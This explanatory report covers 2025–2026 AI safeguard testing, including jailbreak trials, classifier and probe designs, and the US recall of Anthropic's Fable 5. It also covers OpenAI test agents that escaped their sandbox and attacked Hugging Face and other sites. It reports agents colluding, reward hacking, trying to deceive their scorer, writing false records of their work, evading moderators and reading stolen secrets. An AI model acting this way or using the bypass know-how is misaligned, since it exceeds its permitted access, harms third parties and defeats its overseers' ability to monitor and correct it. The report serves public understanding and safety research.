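Safeguards on released models have become much harder to defeat in a few areas, but skilled testers still defeat them. Criminals and at least one state-backed group have also used released models in real attacks. In June 2026 the US government decided to force one of the world's most capable models offline because of a single bypass of its safeguards.

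### The layers of protection

A developer that runs its model behind an API can put several obstacles between a user and a harmful answer. The first is built into the model during training, when the developer rewards it for refusing certain requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. This trained refusal takes no extra computation to run, but anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training, so it gives an open-weight model little protection.

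*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to detect harmful text. The company writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to forbid. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards then writes many questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden, and software creates variations by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. The classifier learns from these examples to score text for harm. It scores each answer as it is being written, so it can cut the answer off partway through.

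Developers also check who their customers are. They can refuse service in some countries, close suspicious accounts and restrict the most capable version of a model to vetted organisations. But new accounts are easy to get. The distillation campaigns against Claude used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The last layer is monitoring, in which developers search records of past use for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one customer probing dozens of company networks. To allow this, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

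Layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. If three layers each missed 10% of harmful requests independently, only one harmful request in 1,000 would get through all three. In practice the failures overlap, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the classifier too. Developers can therefore only find out how strong the whole system is by attacking it.

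### How long expert testers need

Most of the independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers and then tell the developer what they found. They look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that staff found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

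The institute also measured how long its experts needed to get past the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known technique worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, and the testers had to invent a new technique. The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

That figure is accurate, but it is easy to read too much into it. It compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and it is so large partly because the first system lacked protection against a trick that was already public. Seven hours is also less than a day's work for one expert. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, which matters more if the main worry is people without training than if it is a foreign intelligence service.

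Progress was less consistent elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the institute often found it much easier to break a model's safeguards on subjects other than biology. More capable models were hardly any more robust. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

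Xander Davies, who leads the testing team at the UK AI Security Institute, points out in a talk that attackers also improve (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). An hour of expert effort in 2026 may therefore achieve more than an hour did in 2024. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes human hours a less reliable measure of safeguard strength, since an attacker can leave a program running unattended.

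The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is still not long, but it may well be an improvement, because safeguards on hacking used to be much easier to get past than those on biology.

### Anthropic's trials of its classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of any developer. For its first trial, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.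 One person seemed to succeed, but benefited from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype was impractical because it refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Anthropic then built a more lenient version and tested it with automated attacks. According to Anthropic, 86% of the attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

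In February 2025, Anthropic let the public test a model with safeguards for a week. More than 300 people took part, and one found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in prizes. The title of Anthropic's paper cites thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, but that result applies only to a prototype that was too strict to sell.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The first version judged questions and answers separately, but an answer can look harmless until someone reads the question. The new classifier reads both together. This took about 50% more compute, so the researchers added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all the traffic first. In one version, this screen passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. It can tolerate many false alarms because a false alarm leads to a second check, not a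 refusal.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal calculations:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is a list of numbers that the model computes as it processes each token, w and b are numbers that the probe learns in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute a anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word does not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

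The researchers paid testers to attack each version. They recorded a high-risk flaw when a single technique got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each answer had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
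| Cheap check, then expensive check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version adds about 1% to the computing required and flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The reduction in computing is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is only likely, because testers found so few flaws and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between trials. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found three or four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance.

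Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours. According to a footnote, no paid tester got full answers to all eight questions from the previous version either, but experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of a prize trial therefore depends heavily on who takes part, which is a reason not to rely on it.

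Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, and it answered 74% correctly under normal conditions. Under two known jailbreaks, its accuracy fell to 32% and 49%. The researchers found this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

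These figures suggest that Anthropic has so far kept its promise not to let its weapons classifiers become weaker than the first generation.

### Misuse by criminals and spies

Trials show what testers can do within a set of rules. Evidence of what real attackers have done comes mostly from developers, who publish the cases they catch.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The model did much of the technical work and helped set the amounts.

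That November, Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The operators had given the model false information about who they were and what the work was for.

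Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them, and notifying victims and the authorities. It published a report about two months after it first detected the activity. The report did not say when the campaign had begun, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed. Some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details other companies would need to check their own networks or verify the story.

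The model's trained refusals failed, and account monitoring worked only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Real-time blocking probably played little part, since Anthropic notes that even Opus 4.6, released several months later, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. The model's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. Later models make fewer such mistakes, so developers can't count on this protection for long.

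### The release and recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to block the underlying Mythos model's hacking skills. It set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

By the time Fable 5 launched, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a prize programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. According to Anthropic, an unnamed partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, each in a single message, and it complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques.

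Franco (2026), who runs an AI security laboratory in Turin, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with software that made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with the partner's finding, because the partner's requests were single messages, while Franco's software tried repeatedly. Franco's requests also covered ten kinds of harm, and Fable 5's new classifiers probably guarded against only a few of them.

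Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 too. Its researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. They told Anthropic, and then on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. He did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

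The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials said they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing the two models under export controls, so that no foreign national could use them without the government's approval.

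The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

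### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the company had seen the model find as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also warned that recalling models over bypasses like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

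Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass". She considered it the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*), and thought that no one could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse at defence. Her opinion alone is limited evidence because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. But Alex Stamos, then security chief at the start-up Corridor, organised an open letter making a similar case, and about 100 security professionals signed it.

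The government saw the matter differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials did not think other companies' models posed the same danger, because none was as capable as Mythos.

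The government's argument has some merit. With Fable 5, Anthropic released to the public a model it had called too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and the classifiers were a particularly important part of those safeguards. Officials who heard of a gap on Thursday could not know by Friday how large it was, and the British testers' progress suggested that a bigger one might exist. But the government's argument depends on what else the bypass might have allowed. Mythos was special because it could combine vulnerabilities into complete attacks on its own, and nobody has shown that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do that. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but the official's published account doesn't include the results.

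The order was also a poor match for the problem. It restricted users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, which would explain the focus on foreigners. But Semafor gave no evidence for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

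Anthropic has an interest in a strict definition of a jailbreak. The same issue had come up days earlier, when a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That is a sensible test of danger but too generous a test of whether a safeguard worked, because a user who gets an answer the developer meant to block has beaten the safeguard, even if the answer is harmless.

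### Whether the order was political

Many people suspected that the order was not only about software. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation never before applied to an American company. Sacks had previously accused Anthropic of being "woke". According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the choice of Moussouris had made the dispute worse, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

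Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The letter relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems, especially ones whose users never receive the software.

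Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and some of the evidence supports him. The original warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were alarmed that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. The company thought to be involved denied any ties. The government held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for review soon afterwards, although OpenAI's relations with the White House were much better.

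The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely alarmed and already distrusted the company. The distrust may explain the 90-minute deadline better than it explains the decision to act. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", which seems a fair description whatever the motive.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back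 the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that government researchers at CAISI found both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had led to the shutdown, "extraordinarily strong".

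The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and censored answers to basic biology questions. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities. It is therefore hard to see how the new classifier made software safer, though it may have reassured the government.

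Anthropic also made broader commitments to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and put staff and computing power into joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown would have been a concern during the sale.

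The most useful result may be a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easily others could find it. How much a jailbreak adds changes over time. For example, help with finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been extremely valuable before its disclosure in 2021, but adds nothing now that ordinary scanners detect it.

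A shared scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about in June. Anthropic wrote the draft right after arguing that the bypass added nothing new, and the first criterion supports that argument, so someone other than the developer should probably do the scoring.

### What "robust" can mean

During the dispute, officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer can offer that. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or make them take substantial resources to develop, and to catch the ones that worked before people could use them widely.

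Attackers can get past a safeguard with a high blocking rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing accounts and watching for repeated failures therefore matter as much as the classifier, since they limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

An attacker also has to discover a universal jailbreak only once. After that, anyone who has it can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and blocks it. A model that takes seven hours to break could easily be safer than one that takes 40 hours, if the first model's developer notices the jailbreak within a day and the second's takes three months.

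Testers and developers now publish good figures on how long it takes to break a model's safeguards, but very little on how long a successful jailbreak goes unnoticed. The few known cases are not encouraging. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign after the group had broken into some of its targets, and it learned from an outside tip that people were using Mythos Preview without permission. A developer that calls its safeguards robust should say which kind of misuse it means, how much effort an attacker would need, and how soon it would expect to notice the misuse.

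Outsiders can check the first two claims only if the developer gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, although Anthropic had limited that model to selected organisations. The institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, and eWeek asked why that model was different.

Safeguards can be worth having even if they eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong protection on the most capable models delays when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, and that defenders can use the delay to prepare. To prepare for cyberattacks, they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them with the same tools. The delay can be short, though. In Anthropic's own tests, several cheaper models could already do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do within three days of its release.

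## What happened when OpenAI's models left their test environment?

Developers usually run cyber evaluations with a model's safeguards off and rely on a sandbox to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's sandbox failed, and agents being tested got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

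Most of the detail comes from two documents published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is a study of the agents' conduct that outside researchers carried out for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

### Warnings in May and June

The first incidents happened in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise that depended on several online documents. The agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. It spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to get online, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a file it could not reach and tried to get it from other agents, though they were supposed to work separately.

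By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet without permission. Some had also started using credentials that Hugging Face's users had publicly exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but both involved the same site and the same kind of credential. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed both the forbidden internet access and the contact between agents. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about it.

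The July attack came from agents working on ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of a service that many of OpenAI's agents shared. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were communicating and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

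This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, and OpenAI has not explained the advice. Staff who run a hacking test expect to see hacking, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. But the tasks involved attacking designated programs, which did not include OpenAI's own network.

### The outage and the restart

The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, they overloaded the shared service and it went down. Responders who investigated the next day found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt version running, had blocked the flaw the agents had used and had restricted the requests agents could make to the service.

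OpenAI described this episode in August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The fix made one way out harder to use, but the agents still had the same tasks and reasons to look for another. The managers in charge of incident response also did not yet understand that agents were working together. The responders of 27 June had already come across this, but the information had not reached the people who decided whether it was safe to restart.

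### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. They did it by exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure, some of them previously unknown.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them on to others. The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems began early on 11 July. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single server to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

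By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network, and copied some private data into public parts of the site. They changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached a released product.

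OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because the attack seemed useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

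The attack also affected outside parties other than Hugging Face. The agents used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that the customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents also stored material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI has not named.

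### Detection and admission

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, where agents in another ExploitGym run were attacking OpenAI itself. These agents apparently ran on a different unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and similar data) from OpenAI's cloud storage. Some belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

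The agents therefore read the secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, and almost three hours before anyone began to shut them down. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and reports that neither affected its customers' data. It does not list any model weights among the things the agents reached, or say whether any of the 956 secrets could have led to weights.

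On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in to its systems, and its investigation had found an address belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, eight weeks after its agents first got online without permission.

The company then shut down the research model and its relatives and locked away their weights. Staff reported this complete by 23 July, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the same family. OpenAI seems not to have had a full list of where these models were running.

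Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is hard to dispute, because the monitoring did not identify the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and the alert that eventually exposed OpenAI's connection to it came only because agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems.

### Why the agents did it

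OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In its account, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. This was worse because some tasks were impossible, the agents could work on them for a very long time, and they could influence one another.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could spend more effort on a task were also more likely to join the discussion.

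Wijk and colleagues agree about the impossible tasks but give a different motive for attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their method and fail them for using a forbidden one. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

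How to prevent this behavior depends on the agents' motive. If they are only after answers, a developer can keep the answers somewhere safer. But if they aim to deceive whatever grades them, they have an incentive to do so on any task that a program scores. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false records of what an agent had done. All the false records that they found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about tricking the scorer, not people.

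OpenAI also calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events, but its own findings make that difficult to accept. The agents in May had impossible tasks too, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't easily make sure every task is solvable when training at its scale. It also found that some agents had earned rewards for cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received full credit. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

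The missed warnings may have contributed to this. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had unauthorised internet access and contact with one another. Stopping that behaviour in May would have closed a security gap and might also have kept the model from learning to rely on it.

### The hundredfold claim

OpenAI argues that its customers are much safer than these tests suggest, because the agents in July lacked the protections it puts around its products. The classifiers were off, as was a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and the agents lacked the standing instructions that tell a product to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the production software and instructions in place.

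Some reduction is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence for its size. It comes from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI did not publish the number of runs or the rates before and after. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the Codex set-up in another. The phrase "can drop" also does not specify how often the reduction is smaller.

A hundredfold reduction might not be enough, either. It would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's systems and the others followed. Customers also run far more agents than OpenAI does in any one test, so even a very low rate could produce incidents.

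The claim also doesn't address internal testing, where the attack took place. These tests have to run without those safeguards, so a safer product does not make them safer, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for customers. OpenAI has since tightened its network controls and monitoring, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

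### What the reports leave out

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which would show how clearly it had told them what was off limits. The company's report also contains no code and leaves out the examples of agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's account of the same attack covers less but includes code and evidence from its systems.

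The outside review provides some of the missing information about the prompt. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another method. Careless wording is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The review had limits, most of which the researchers disclosed. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, restricted the period to 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the text. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were adequate. The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

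Wijk and colleagues also received far too much material to read, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis for them. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from allowing similar investigations. They acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the work.

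Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air crash investigators get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a similar proposal from METR that outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which they could do in this case.

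The criticism is fair, but OpenAI gave outsiders much more than companies usually do. It extended the visits when the researchers found gaps in their data, and it shared the agents' unedited reasoning. Without that access, the public would probably still think the agents had been looking for an answer key. The review is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it doesn't show that the problem was confined to that week.

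### What outsiders found later

In September, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of such cases, notes in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* that the attack had not been disclosed before.

The same three researchers, with Cormac Slade Byrd, had reported about a week earlier that OpenAI's agents had been editing little-used public wikis. The agents were apparently working on a web research exercise and were allowed some internet access. According to Willison's timeline, they began posting to a dormant German developers' wiki on 24 May, and a volunteer noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they detected that a moderator was deleting their pages, they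 started making backup copies.

Activity on the wiki stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company knew several days before the alert of 27 June that its agents were misusing an outside website. But that is a guess, and the exercise may simply have ended.

These reports led the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to search its own records. On 5 October, it announced that it had found activity by agents it believed to be OpenAI's. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agents had edited its wikis without approval, though almost all the edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see. The agents had also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool. Their heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but the foundation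 found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Wikipedia does allow bots if their operators disclose them and volunteer editors approve them (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026).

The most sensitive target was a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Bot Mutiny dates the intrusion to June. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in October that the company had since added monitoring so staff could intervene immediately if a model in training got online improperly, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison. Most other details of the case, including what data the agent could see, are poorly documented.

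OpenAI's technical report covers events as far back as April but mentions none of these four cases. The report was about Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have considered them out of scope, or it may not have known about all of them in August, and either explanation is concerning. The four cases, along with a separate testing error at the security firm Irregular that let an OpenAI model into a real website, show that the July attack was the most serious of several incidents. They also make OpenAI's emphasis on hacking tests with the safeguards off less convincing, since the wiki agents were doing ordinary research.

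### The states' inquiries

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The state attorneys general (2026) told the company to preserve its records and said it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

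They also asked OpenAI to stop some of its tests. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, this request was narrower than most coverage suggested. It applied only to internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced, complex attacks, and only until OpenAI could show that it could run them safely. That is a reasonable condition. A permanent ban would be riskier, because a developer that stops testing for hacking skills will not know which of its models have them.

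The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further, announcing a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 24 August. OpenAI had until 14 September to answer its 16 requests. One request is for the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern. Those people could explain what happened to the early warnings and who knew about them. But the 15 states had also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and staff may be less willing to speak up if their names end up in a government file.

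California and Delaware may have more leverage because their attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the state would not object to the restructuring and had secured action on safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. These two states can ask whether OpenAI kept specific promises, while the others have to apply laws written mainly to protect consumers to the attack.

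Bonta opened an investigation by early September and has since issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Delaware then issued its own subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI, arguing that the breach violated California's anti-hacking law. As of early December 2026, none of the states appears to have announced findings or penalties.

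## What other tests let models act on real systems?

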